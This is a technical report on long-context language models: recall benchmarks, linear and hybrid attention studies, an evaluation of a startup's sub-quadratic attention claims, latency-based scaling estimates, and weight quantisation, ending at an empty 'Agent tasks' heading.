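Even when SETH seemed safe, these results had little bearing on ordinary text, because they concern guarantees that hold for every input, including inputs designed to be difficult. Haverbeck and colleagues note that a fast method can still work well on typical inputs. The tasks are also harder than most questions about a document. Comparing 1,000 documents with each other involves 499,500 pairs, but finding one clause in a contract takes a single pass through the text.

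### The main tests and what they miss

#### Finding one item

The simplest test, often called "needle in a haystack", is to hide one sentence in a long text and ask the model for that sentence's contents. The hidden sentence looks nothing like the text around it. For example, it might give a "magic number" for a particular word.

The odd sentence makes the test too easy for linear models by giving them a strong cue to store it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that two kinds of linear model with 8 billion parameters scored 100% on one version of this test at 8,000 tokens. With only 2,000 tokens of background text, the same kinds of model recalled an ordinary birth year at most 68% of the time.

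#### RULER

RULER, which several of the studies above used, is harder and more informative than a single search. Eight of its 13 tasks are searches, some with several hidden items. The others include tracing a chain of variables, counting words and answering questions. But its average score can stay about the same when one skill improves and another gets worse.

In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, for example, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed the position information from the full-attention layers of a hybrid with 660 million parameters. Its overall RULER average rose from 46.1 to 52.9, and its average on the eight searches rose from 65.9 to 82.3. But if the overall average gives all 13 tasks equal weight, the average on the other five fell from about 14.5 to 5.8.

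#### Telling similar items apart

MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) tests repeated-item retrieval. A long conversation contains several answers to the same request, such as four poems about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce a particular one, such as the third. To do this, it must keep the poems separate and remember their order. This is a better test of interference because the items have similar keys.

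#### Combining facts

Multi-step questions require the model to find one fact and use it to find another. For example, the text might include "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the question might be "When was Bob born?"

A multi-step test can also be too hard to separate the models. Allen-Zhu asked questions like this with three possible years, so guessing would score 33%. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Even with no background text, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than guessing, at about 50%. Similar low scores on such a test don't show that two designs are equally good. For a reasoning model, it makes more sense to allow the intermediate steps, since people will use it that way.

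#### Long agent tasks

An agent may read dozens of files, run programs and make changes over several hours. It has to recall earlier instructions and results many times, so a small error rate matters much more than in a test with one question. If a task needs 50 separate recalls and each succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. At 99.5% per recall, the chance is 78%.

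This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. An agent can reopen a file, so it may do better than the calculation predicts. Agent tasks also test planning and coding, so a low score doesn't prove that recall is the problem. They work best alongside a simpler recall test.

### Why average prediction loss hides the problem

Developers often compare designs by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token, averaged over a large body of text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. Most tokens are predictable from the last few words or from general knowledge, so failures to recall distant text barely affect the average.

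Suppose 5 tokens in a 1,000-token text depend on exact recall. One model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 each time, and another gives it 0.1. The second model's loss is higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, on each of those tokens, but its average loss over the whole text is only 0.011 higher. A small improvement on the other 995 tokens would cancel out that difference.

Real models show the same pattern. The best of Allen-Zhu's linear models with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 9.20 on Wikipedia text, compared with 9.60 for a standard transformer. The difference in average loss is 0.043, nearly four times the penalty in the example. Every linear model of that size had a lower perplexity than the standard transformer but was worse at recalling a birth year after only 500 tokens of background. Jelassi and colleagues had earlier found that Mamba had lower perplexity than Pythia,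 a family of transformers, but was much worse at looking up numbers in a phone book in the prompt.

### Linear models learn recall slowly

Allen-Zhu's study is the largest controlled comparison of the three discussed here. It trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Sixteen were transformers and 48 were purely linear models, which used Mamba-2, gated linear attention (linear attention with decay) or Gated DeltaNet. The linear models all had the same amount of memory. The study trained every design at two or three learning rates so that a poorly chosen rate wouldn't decide the result.

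Each recall test contained five statements about people's birth years, spread through unrelated Wikipedia text, followed by a question about the first person. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the largest models.

| Background tokens | Transformers, 8B | Linear models, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1–100 | 99.1–100 |
| 500 | 99.5–100 | 94.9–98.2 |
| 2,000 | above 97 | 68.2 at best |
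| 4,000 | 94.6 for the better design | 50.2 at best |

The linear models could do the task, since they answered almost perfectly without background text. They also had enough memory, as each layer of the 8-billion-parameter models stored about a million numbers, far more than five names and years would need. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that they did worse with background text because they had not learned what to keep. The question comes last, so a linear model has to store the birth years before anything in the text shows that they will matter. A transformer doesn't have to learn this because it keeps every token in its cache.

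Larger models did better. At 2,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet's score rose from 48% with 1.3 billion parameters to 55% with 3 billion and 68% with 8 billion. Allen-Zhu acknowledges that much longer training or better data might close the gap at these short lengths.

The delta rule, which corrects the memory before writing to it, didn't consistently help. Gated linear attention, which lacks it, scored 48%, 71% and 67% on the same test. All of these versions included Canon layers, small connections that let each token draw directly on the three before it. Allen-Zhu suggests that much of the delta rule's usual benefit comes from the same kind of mixing between nearby tokens.

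Full attention doesn't guarantee good recall either. A standard transformer with 1.3 billion parameters scored only 40% with 4,000 background tokens, which is close to the maximum length in its training. Adding Canon layers and changing how the model encoded position raised the score to 93%.

These models weren't trained beyond the initial stage, and they didn't combine linear and full attention. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on linear layers alone, but they don't measure how well a finished hybrid such as Qwen3.5 or Kimi K3 recalls its context.

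### What each kind of layer does in a hybrid

#### Full attention carries distant information

Qiao and colleagues compared a full-attention model with six hybrids, each with full attention in half its layers. The remaining layers used sliding windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens in three of the hybrids and were linear in the other three. The main comparison used models with up to 217 million parameters, trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

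Ordinary loss was almost the same for every design. LongPPL, a second measure that focuses on tokens that depend on distant text, differed a lot between designs early in training. These gaps shrank as training continued, and the hybrids ended up close to the full-attention model.

Qiao and colleagues then limited how far back each kind of layer could read. Limiting the full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens made LongPPL much worse, but the same limit on the linear or window layers made little difference. Even the linear layers, which could in principle remember the whole text, were contributing little distant information.

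The choice of efficient layer affected how quickly the full-attention layers learned long-range retrieval. They learned it faster when the window layers had smaller windows. With a 2,048-token window, the window layers could already supply most of what the model needed to predict the next token, so learning long-range retrieval would improve its predictions less.

#### Linear layers help decide what to look for

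In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) examined finished hybrids from the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 families. Each prompt listed eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value paired with one key. This recall task is very short, but it let the researchers trace what each layer did.

In Qwen3.5-9B, the first layer to look up the answer was a full-attention layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts with the same list but different questions. They took the outputs of the three linear-attention layers just before that layer in the first prompt and copied them into the second, at the final token only. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. The linear-attention layers had supplied the information that the full-attention layer used to form its query.

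Removing the same three layers cut the first lookup layer's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later full-attention layers made up for the loss. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, had less of this redundancy, and its accuracy fell to 13%.

The first three linear layers were also essential, and accuracy fell to 1% without them. Replacing them with a simple calculation on each token separately restored perfect retrieval, but perplexity rose from 10.6 to 44.7. A model can therefore do well at either retrieval or prediction while doing badly at the other.

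#### Where the studies agree and conflict

All three studies support keeping some full attention. Allen-Zhu finds that linear layers are unreliable without it, and the other two find that full-attention layers do the lookup in hybrid models.

The two groups' experiments are compatible, although the groups seem to disagree about how much the linear layers contribute. Qiao and colleagues argue that these layers mainly affect how the full-attention layers learn, while Zeng and colleagues find that retrieval can collapse without them. Qiao and colleagues kept the linear layers but limited their range to 2,048 tokens, which is enough to read a question at the end of the prompt and build a query from it. Zeng and colleagues removed whole layers, but their prompts were too short to show whether linear layers carry information over long distances.

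Two studies disagree more clearly about which of the more efficient layers is best. Qiao and colleagues found that the choice matters little after enough training, whereas Liu and colleagues found that linear hybrids outperformed window hybrids after training on long texts. Liu and colleagues trained on 50 billion tokens of short text and then only 5 billion tokens of longer text, so the linear hybrids may have learned faster, and their advantage might have shrunk with more training. The models in both studies had at most 3 billion parameters, and nobody has settled the question at the size of a frontier model.

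### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company MiniMax released MiniMax-01, a large commercial model that used linear attention in most of its layers. For every full-attention layer, it had seven layers of Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention in which each head has a fixed rate of decay. In October 2025, the company released M2, which returned to full attention in every layer.

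MiniMax said at the time that its hybrid had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks during development, but that clear weaknesses in complex, multi-step reasoning appeared only at a larger scale. The company also found the supporting software less mature. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision storage and harder to combine with reusing earlier computation and with speculative decoding, which generates several tokens at once.

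MiniMax's account fits Allen-Zhu's finding that standard benchmarks can miss weak recall. But it comes from one company and covers one design, which had a fixed decay and relatively few full-attention layers. Alibaba and Moonshot AI have since released large hybrids with newer linear layers and more full attention, so MiniMax's experience doesn't show that every hybrid has the same weakness.

MiniMax didn't stay with full attention permanently. Its later model M3 uses sparse attention, according to Liu and colleagues.

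### How to test a model before choosing it

A short test on your own material is more useful than a published average. It can take an afternoon:

1. Write about 100 questions with definite answers from documents like the ones you will use. Include facts that are easy to confuse, such as several dates, prices or versions of the same clause.
2. Ask each question with only the relevant passage. If the model fails here, the problem isn't long-context recall.
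3. Add unrelated documents to reach 8,000 tokens, then 32,000, and then the longest context you need. Put the relevant passage at the beginning, middle and end in different trials, and always ask the question last. The fall in the score from step 2 measures how much the model loses as the context grows.
4. Add some questions that combine two or three facts from different places. Let the model reason before answering if you would do so in normal use.
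5. Run a few complete tasks of the kind you want it to do, and check whether it forgets instructions or earlier results.
6. Repeat the test with a full-attention model of similar ability. If both models lose the same amount, cheaper attention probably isn't the cause.

The test should use the same model file, program and cache settings as the planned setup, because quantisation and sparse attention can change the result. If two models each get about 90 of 100 questions right, a gap of up to 8 points could easily be chance. The questions on which the models disagree are more informative than the totals.

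## Checking a claim of sub-quadratic scaling

Recall tests measure what a cheaper model loses. It also has to be cheaper in the way its developer claims. "Sub-quadratic" describes how cost grows as the context gets longer, so one speed figure can't establish it. A model can be 50 times as fast as another at one length and still have quadratic costs. A convincing claim needs four kinds of evidence:

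1. The cost of the whole model at several lengths, including any step that chooses which tokens to read. If each doubling of the context only doubles the cost, growth is linear. If the cost starts to quadruple, growth is quadratic.
2. Times measured on named hardware, as well as counts of operations.
3. Quality scores at the same length and with the same settings as the speed figures.
4. A fair baseline, meaning the best method that a buyer could use instead.

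The first requirement matters because changing a model's attention leaves the rest of its computation the same. Suppose a new design cut GLM-4.7's attention operations by a factor of 64.5 at a million tokens. Prefill operations for the whole model would fall by a factor of only about 24. At 128K tokens, the same design would cut attention operations by a factor of 8 and prefill operations for the whole model by a factor of 3.6.

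*Latent Sparse Attention* shows how much the baseline matters. The method groups keys into a hierarchy of clusters so that a query doesn't have to score every key. For prefill in one attention layer at ten million tokens, it was 72.4 times as fast as full attention in one model and 22.7 times as fast as the existing sparse attention in another. The two models also differ in other ways, but the second figure is more relevant to someone already using a sparse model.

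### What Subquadratic discloses about SubQ

Subquadratic, a Miami startup, announced a model called SubQ in May 2026. In *Introducing SubQ*, co-founder Dangel (2026) called it the first language model with a "fully subquadratic" architecture, in which computation grows linearly with context length. Dangel also wrote that the design cuts attention computation almost 1,000-fold, citing a research result at 12 million tokens. The first product, SubQ 1M-Preview, was open only to private testers.

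SubQ uses what its developer, Subquadratic, calls Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA). According to the company's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026), SSA selects positions for each query by their content and then computes exact attention over those positions. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) does this too, so the claimed difference is in how much computation selection takes. In June, *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, stated that selection, retrieval and attention in SSA each scale linearly with the length of the text. The report doesn't explain how, and places the mechanism outside its scope.

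Linear growth in total compute is a strong claim because it means the work per token stays fixed, so the selector can examine only a limited number of items for each query, even with 12 million tokens in the cache. The selector probably relies on some kind of index built as the text arrives, and an index can miss relevant tokens. *Latent Sparse Attention* and *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* describe their indexes openly, so other researchers can check how the search works, but outsiders have to rely on measurements to evaluate SubQ. The claim for the tree method is weaker than SubQ's, since its total compute is sub-quadratic but more than linear.

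### The 64.5-fold cut in attention operations

Ramirez and colleagues compare the operations in SSA with those in full attention:

| Context | Reduction in attention operations |
|---|---|
| 32K | 2.1× |
| 128K | 8.0× |
| 512K | 31.5× |
| 1M | 64.5× |

The reduction roughly doubles whenever the context doubles, as it would if SSA's computation grew linearly. But these figures seem to leave out the computation needed to select tokens. In a text of 1,048,576 tokens, a query under full attention attends to 524,288 tokens on average. If SSA attends to 8,192 instead, the reduction is 64-fold. The same number gives an 8-fold reduction at 128K tokens and the 0.13% of token pairs that Ramirez and colleagues report at 12 million tokens. Attending to the selected tokens therefore accounts for almost the entire count, leaving very little for finding them.

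Their comparison with DeepSeek has the same problem. They calculate that a DSA layer needs 17.1 times as many operations as an SSA layer at a million tokens. They count 9.13 quadrillion operations for DSA's indexer and 0.57 quadrillion for its attention. SSA's total is also 0.57 quadrillion, and it equals DSA's attention figure at every length compared, so it includes nothing for selection. The comparison also assumes that both designs read 2,048 tokens per query, a quarter of what SSA seems to have used in the long-context tests. If SSA read 8,192 tokens per query, its advantage over DSA would be about fourfold before adding the operations needed for selection.

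Measured times are better evidence. Subquadratic hired Appen, a company that evaluates other companies' models, to test SSA. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*, reviewed the main code and timed it against FlashAttention-2 on an NVIDIA B200. At a million tokens, SSA took 0.381 seconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4 seconds, 56 times as long. Between 128K and a million tokens, SSA's time grew about eightfold, in proportion to the length. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh describe these timings as end-to-end, which suggests that they include selection. The timings are good evidence that the attention mechanism scales roughly linearly up to a million tokens, but they don't cover the whole model.

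The baselines make the gain look larger than many buyers would see. Appen's operation count implies that FlashAttention-2 ran at about 425 trillion operations per second, roughly a fifth of the B200's 16-bit peak. FlashAttention-4 can reach 71% of that peak. If it did so in this test and SSA's speed stayed the same, the 56-fold advantage would shrink to about 15-fold. The 64.5-fold figure assumes that the comparison model uses full attention in every layer. Against a hybrid with full attention in a quarter of its layers, the figure would be about 16-fold.

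### Quality where the savings are largest

Dangel's launch announcement gave two scores on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can tell similar items apart in a long conversation. The research model scored 83, but the production model available to customers scored 65.9 in third-party testing. The announcement compared these with 32.2 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 74 for GPT-5.5. The company's article on SSA also lists the older Claude Opus 4.6 at 78.3, so the production model scored below both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6.

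Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh then reported 86.2% on the hardest version of MRCR, which has eight similar items, using 100 conversations of 524K to 1,049K tokens. They describe the model as Subquadratic's latest but don't explain how it differs from the one that scored 65.9%. With 100 conversations, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap.

The June results for the next model, SubQ-1.1-Small, do not include MRCR. Ramirez and colleagues write that the versions with the best MRCR scores often did worse on practical work, such as analysing contracts and large codebases. That is plausible, because developers can train a model too narrowly for one test. But the company's own staff scored the practical tasks, and without MRCR there is no public check on how well this model separates similar items at a million tokens.

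The remaining tests don't match the efficiency claim well. SubQ-1.1-Small scored 99.12% on RULER, but at 128K tokens, where SSA reduces operations 8-fold rather than 64.5-fold. At one million tokens and beyond, the technical report includes only searches for a single hidden item, the easiest kind of recall test. It lists scores of 100% at one and two million tokens and 98%, or 49 of 50, at six and 12 million. The report attributes the scores at six and 12 million to SubQ-1.1-Small, but *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026), which describes a second test that Subquadratic commissioned from Appen, attributes them to a "nano variant".

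Subquadratic built SubQ-1.1-Small from an existing open-weight model with a context of 262K tokens, replacing its full attention with SSA and training it further. Some of the model's knowledge and coding ability therefore came from the original developer, though this doesn't undermine the efficiency claim. The technical report doesn't name the original model or compare scores before and after conversion, so it is unclear how much the switch to SSA reduced quality.

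The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* says that the launch drew comparisons with Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, and that Subquadratic turned to Appen in response. It also quotes Will Depue, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, who thought that Subquadratic might have built something useful, but that "the public evidence does not yet justify the stronger claim" of having solved the quadratic bottleneck. At that point only a handful of people had access to the model. In May, Subquadratic also promised a public evaluation by another firm, LayerLens, that would cover the model's limitations.

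### Inferring scaling from the outside

Outsiders can learn something about a closed model's scaling by timing it. Epoch AI measured time to first token for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The companies' prices suggested that their costs might grow differently with input length, because OpenAI charges twice as much per input token for requests above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same price per token at any length.

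The prompts ranged from about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens of text from Project Gutenberg. Each asked the model to reply with one word, and reasoning was switched off, so at long lengths most of the wait should come from prefill. Every prompt began with the same 2,000 or so tokens, which the provider had already cached, followed by a new 16-digit number that prevented the provider from reusing earlier work on the rest of the prompt. Keeping the opening the same made the Claude timings less erratic, perhaps because the requests then went to the same machines.

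Epoch AI sent one request at a time and shuffled the lengths within each round, so that a busy period on the servers wouldn't affect only the long prompts. It made between 30 and 112 requests per model and fitted this curve:

time = α + βx + γx²

Here x is the prompt length in millions of tokens and time is in seconds. The first term is a fixed delay, the second grows linearly and the third quadratically. The fit gives less weight to unusually slow requests. A later appendix adds GPT-6 Astra.

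| Model | α | β | γ | 95% interval for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.65 | 5.54 | 8.03 | 6.82 to 9.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 11.57 | 10.42 | 8.97 to 13.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 13.12 | −0.21 | −1.22 to 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.80 | 20.36 | 1.58 | −6.30 to 9.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.48 | 20.48 | 11.63 | 8.62 to 16.24 |

The intervals come from a similar fit, repeated on resampled data. For the three GPT models, they lie well above zero, so the curvature is clear. For Sonnet 5, the interval is narrow and includes zero, so its latency is close to linear over this range. Opus 5's timings were much noisier, and its interval includes both zero and Terra's value of 8.03, so it is unclear whether Opus 5 is closer to Sonnet 5 or to Terra. For the four original models, Epoch AI also tried two other fits that treat some of the wait as queueing delay, and reached the same conclusions.

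For Terra at one million tokens, slightly longer than the longest prompt tested, the fitted time is

0.65 + 5.54 + 8.03 = 14.2 seconds.

The squared term accounts for 8.0 of those seconds, or 56%. At 100,000 tokens, the same formula gives 1.3 seconds, of which the squared term accounts for only 0.08. A test that stopped at 100,000 tokens would have shown almost no curvature.

Terra becomes slower than Sonnet 5 only at about 900,000 tokens, though. At 500,000 tokens, the fitted times are 5.4 seconds for Terra and 7.0 for Sonnet. If the same curves held at ten million tokens, which is beyond the range of the test, Terra would take about 14 minutes and Sonnet, whose fit is linear, would take about two. Epoch AI treats such extrapolations as a stress test, not as forecasts.

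A later comparison shows that scaling can change a lot between versions of a model. GPT-6 Sol scaled much like GPT-5.6 Sol, with γ at 11.70, but γ fell by 59% to 4.77 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The newer version took longer on a 50,000-token prompt (2.34 seconds compared with 1.32) but less time on an 850,000-token prompt (15.14 seconds compared with 17.43).

### What latency can't reveal

Epoch AI proposes that full attention contributes much less to Claude's long-context processing than to GPT's. This reading of the Sonnet 5 results is reasonable, but latency can't show which design the model uses. Sliding windows, linear layers and sparse attention can all make latency grow almost linearly, and so can a hybrid whose few full-attention layers add little latency at these lengths.

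A nearly straight line also doesn't prove that a model is sub-quadratic. The interval for Sonnet 5 includes values of γ up to 1.29, which would add only 1.3 seconds at one million tokens but 129 seconds at ten million, about as much as the linear part. DSA would be similarly hard to recognise, because its indexer's compute grows quadratically with a small constant.

The provider's hardware also affects the curve. If a company used more chips for longer prompts, latency would rise more slowly with prompt length even though the amount of computation hadn't changed. The drop in γ for GPT-6.1 Sol could therefore come from a new attention design, different hardware or better software. Time to first token is also a poor guide to how fast the model writes a long answer, and it doesn't measure whether the model recalls the text it has read.

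### Timing SubQ's latest model

Outsiders have been able to test Subquadratic's claims more directly since December 2, 2026, when the company made SubQ Savant, a model with a context of four million tokens, generally available. According to a SiliconANGLE article (Dotson, 2026), the company chose four million over its earlier 12 million to give customers time to get used to such long contexts.

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a time to first token of 10.28 seconds at one million tokens and 45.00 seconds at four million. Quadrupling the length made the wait 4.4 times as long, whereas purely quadratic growth would have made it 16 times as long. These times cover the whole model, so they are stronger evidence than timings of a single layer. But they are the company's own measurements, and two data points are too few to distinguish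 a small quadratic term from the effects of a fixed delay or a busy server.

At one million tokens, Savant is only modestly faster than other services. Epoch AI's fits put the wait at 13.4 seconds for Sonnet 5 and 14.2 for Terra, 1.3 and 1.4 times as long as for Savant. The models may differ in size and run on different hardware, so this comparison doesn't measure SSA's efficiency. But it does show that customers shouldn't expect a 64.5-fold cut in attention operations to make the wait anywhere near 64.5 times shorter.

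Savant's operation counts are more complete than the earlier ones because they include selection. Subquadratic reports that an attention layer needs 23 times fewer operations than full attention at 128K tokens and 575 times fewer at four million. The company also says that Savant's compute per token is constant, but these figures imply that SSA's operations per token rise by roughly a quarter over that range. The advantage grows 25-fold while the length grows 32-fold, and it would have grown almost 32-fold if SSA's operation count were exactly linear in length. Even with that rise, the operation count would grow far more slowly than quadratically.

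Savant scored 92.6% on all 13 RULER tasks at four million tokens, so there is now evidence of its quality at the same length as the speed claim. The company lists no score for a competing model at that length and no MRCR score for Savant. Anyone with access to Savant can now run both missing checks by repeating Epoch AI's timings at five or six lengths up to four million tokens and testing at each length whether Savant can tell similar items apart.

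## Shrinking a model to fit local memory

However little attention costs, a model's weights still have to fit in memory. One sum settles most cases:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 4 bits each, the 27 billion parameters of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B take 13.5 GB. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion, takes 142 GB, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, takes 1,400 GB. The table shows the memory of four kinds of machine minus these sizes.

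| Machine | Qwen3.6 27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or laptop, 16 GB | 2.5 GB left | 126 GB short | 1,384 GB short |
| Gaming GPU, 32 GB | 18.5 GB left | 110 GB short | 1,368 GB short |
| Shared memory, 128 GB | 114.5 GB left | 14 GB short | 1,272 GB short |
| Largest desktop, 512 GB | 498.5 GB left | 370 GB left | 888 GB short |

The 27B model would leave only 2.5 GB free on a 16 GB laptop, which is too little for the cache and other programs. Scaling factors also make real files slightly larger. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the 4-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B at 15 GB.

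The same calculation gives the maximum number of bits per weight that will fit on a machine: 8 × (memory − reserve) ÷ parameters. With 20 GB reserved for the cache and other programs, a 128 GB machine has room for about 3 bits per weight for V4-Flash. A 512 GB desktop has room for only 1.4 bits per weight for Kimi K3, fewer than any method described below uses.

Efficient attention doesn't change these numbers, because the table leaves out the cache and so already shows the best result a more efficient design could achieve. Kimi K3's cache for a million tokens is only about 2% of the size of its 4-bit weights. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token, but the table counts all 284 billion because they have to stay in memory.

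That leaves two ways to make a model fit: use fewer bits per weight, or use a model with fewer weights.

### Rounding weights by hand

Quantisation replaces each 16-bit weight with a shorter code. A 4-bit code can take 16 values, from 0 to 15. The software splits each matrix into groups, usually of 32, 64 or 128 weights, and chooses a separate scale for each group.

Suppose a group has just six weights: −0.140, −0.053, 0.007, 0.031, 0.088 and 0.160. The standard method, which Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 4 bits*, set out for any number of bits b, works like this:

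1. Find the step between neighbouring values: s = (max − min)/(2ᵇ − 1) = 0.30/15 = 0.02.
2. Find the code that stands for zero: z = round(−min/s) = 7.
3. Store the code q = round(w/s) + z for each weight w, keeping it between 0 and 15.
4. When the model runs, turn each code back into a weight: s × (q − z).

| Original weight | Stored code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|
| −0.140 | 0 | −0.14 |
| −0.053 | 4 | −0.06 |
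| 0.007 | 7 | 0.00 |
| 0.031 | 9 | 0.04 |
| 0.088 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 0.160 | 15 | 0.16 |

No weight moves by more than half a step, or 0.01. But if the last weight were 1.36 instead of 0.16, the step would grow to 0.1, and the other five weights would become −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1. A single outlier would remove most of the differences between them. Rounding the original group to 2 bits has the same effect on those five weights, because having only four codes also makes the step 0.1.

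Giving each group of weights its own scale limits an outlier's effect to the weights in its group. Smaller groups limit the effect to fewer weights but require storing more scales. A 16-bit scale adds 0.125 bits per weight in groups of 128, and 0.5 bits in groups of 32.

Better methods also account for how each weight affects the layer's output. GPTQ runs sample text, called calibration data, through the model. It then rounds the weights a few at a time, adjusting the remaining ones to compensate for the error from rounding. AWQ uses calibration data to find the most important channels and rescales them so that rounding harms them less.

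These methods can make a large difference at the same number of bits. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six reasoning benchmarks. The model's average score was 72.5 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, it was 61.2 with plain rounding, 71.6 with GPTQ and 73.2 with AWQ. Each benchmark had at most 100 questions, so the gap between GPTQ and AWQ is weak evidence that AWQ is better.

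At 2 bits, compressing weights in groups preserves accuracy better than rounding them one at a time. A codebook method can replace eight weights at once with the closest of 65,536 stored patterns. Storing the pattern's number takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight. On question-answering tests, models compressed with the ordinary 2-bit methods that Sukthanker and colleagues tried scored about 29%, no better than guessing. Models compressed with the best codebook method scored 63% to 66%, compared with 71% to 73% for the original models.

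### Training a model for low precision

GPTQ and AWQ compress a model after training. Quantisation-aware training rounds the weights during training so that the model can adapt to the rounding errors.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes this for the expert weights, which make up most of the model. During post-training, the software keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight. At every step it rounds the master copy to 4 bits, runs the model with the rounded weights, and applies the resulting correction to the master copy. Small corrections can then add up until a weight rounds to a different 4-bit value. According to the Kimi K3 model card, Moonshot AI trained that model for 4-bit weights in a similar way, starting from the supervised fine-tuning stage, in which a model learns from example answers.

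The developer releases these models with 4-bit weights that it has already trained and tested, so running them at 4 bits causes no further loss. The usual saving from 16 to 4 bits is therefore already included in the download, and fitting V4-Flash into 128 GB requires a second round of compression, which it wasn't trained to handle.

Few users could do this training themselves. Sukthanker and colleagues estimate that full quantisation-aware training of a 30-billion-parameter model needs 427 GB of memory, while storing the finished 4-bit model takes about 15 GB.

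Lian and colleagues compared the two approaches at 3 bits on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Quantisation-aware training averaged 68%, compared with 73% for the 16-bit model. GPTQ reached 65% when its calibration data was mathematical reasoning, but only 28% when it was Wikipedia text. Good calibration data therefore made a bigger difference than training did. At 2 bits, training doesn't always give better results. On Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the best codebook method scored 63.3 on question answering without retraining, while two trained methods that rounded weights one at a time scored 53.0 and 57.3.

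### What models lose at each precision

Storing a model's weights at 8 bits barely reduces its performance. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, found an average loss of less than one point across five models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, found no significant loss at 8 bits in newer models working as customer-service agents.

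Below 8 bits, the loss depends on the task and the size of the model. The next table gives Lian and colleagues' results with GPTQ for two Qwen3 models.

| Model and task | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, short questions | 63.7 | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| 4B, reasoning | 72.5 | 71.6 | 67.1 |
| 4B, tool use over several turns | 52.1 | 50.9 | 31.4 |
| 30B, short questions | 73.0 | 73.0 | 71.3 |
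| 30B, reasoning | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| 30B, tool use over several turns | 55.9 | 54.1 | 47.3 |

At 3 bits, the larger model's reasoning score barely changed, but its tool-use score fell by almost nine points, a loss that reasoning tests alone would not show. The quantization method also affects the result. HQQ, which uses no calibration data, cut the larger model's reasoning score to 64.4 at 3 bits.

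#### Long reasoning

A reasoning model builds each step on earlier ones, so small errors can accumulate. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) compressed two other Qwen3 models to 2 bits with GPTQ. The tests below are ordered roughly from easy to hard.

| Test | 32B, 16 bits | 32B, 2 bits | 8B, 16 bits | 8B, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 94.8 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 85.1 |
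| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.8 | 93.3 | 96.1 | 52.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 93.0 | 65.0 | 92.4 | 17.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 66.2 | 42.9 | 59.1 | 17.2 |

On AIME 2026, a harder mathematics competition, the 32B model's score fell from 70.0 to 16.7. Someone who tried the 2-bit version on a few easy questions could conclude that it was as good as the original. These results also show that ordinary 2-bit rounding doesn't always reduce a model to guessing, although it did in Sukthanker and colleagues' tests. The outcome depends on the model and the rounding method as well as the number of bits.

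Compression can also make reasoning longer, which offsets some of the speed gained from smaller weights. An early study, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), found no increase in output length. Lian and colleagues found average increases of 4% for the larger model and 12% for the smaller one at 4 bits with GPTQ, and 19% and 49% at 3 bits. The two studies' results are therefore fairly close at 4 bits, but the increase is clear at 3 bits.

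#### Long contexts

Mekala and colleagues found that 4-bit weights lowered scores more as the input grew. On retrieval tests with 128,000 tokens, the average loss reached 23 points with nf4, the worst method tested and the default in some popular software. With nf4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a retrieval test in 26 languages, while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6. Losses with nf4 were also larger in other widely used languages than in English. These models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones, but a good score on short prompts doesn't show that a 4-bit model will handle long documents well.

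#### Agent tasks

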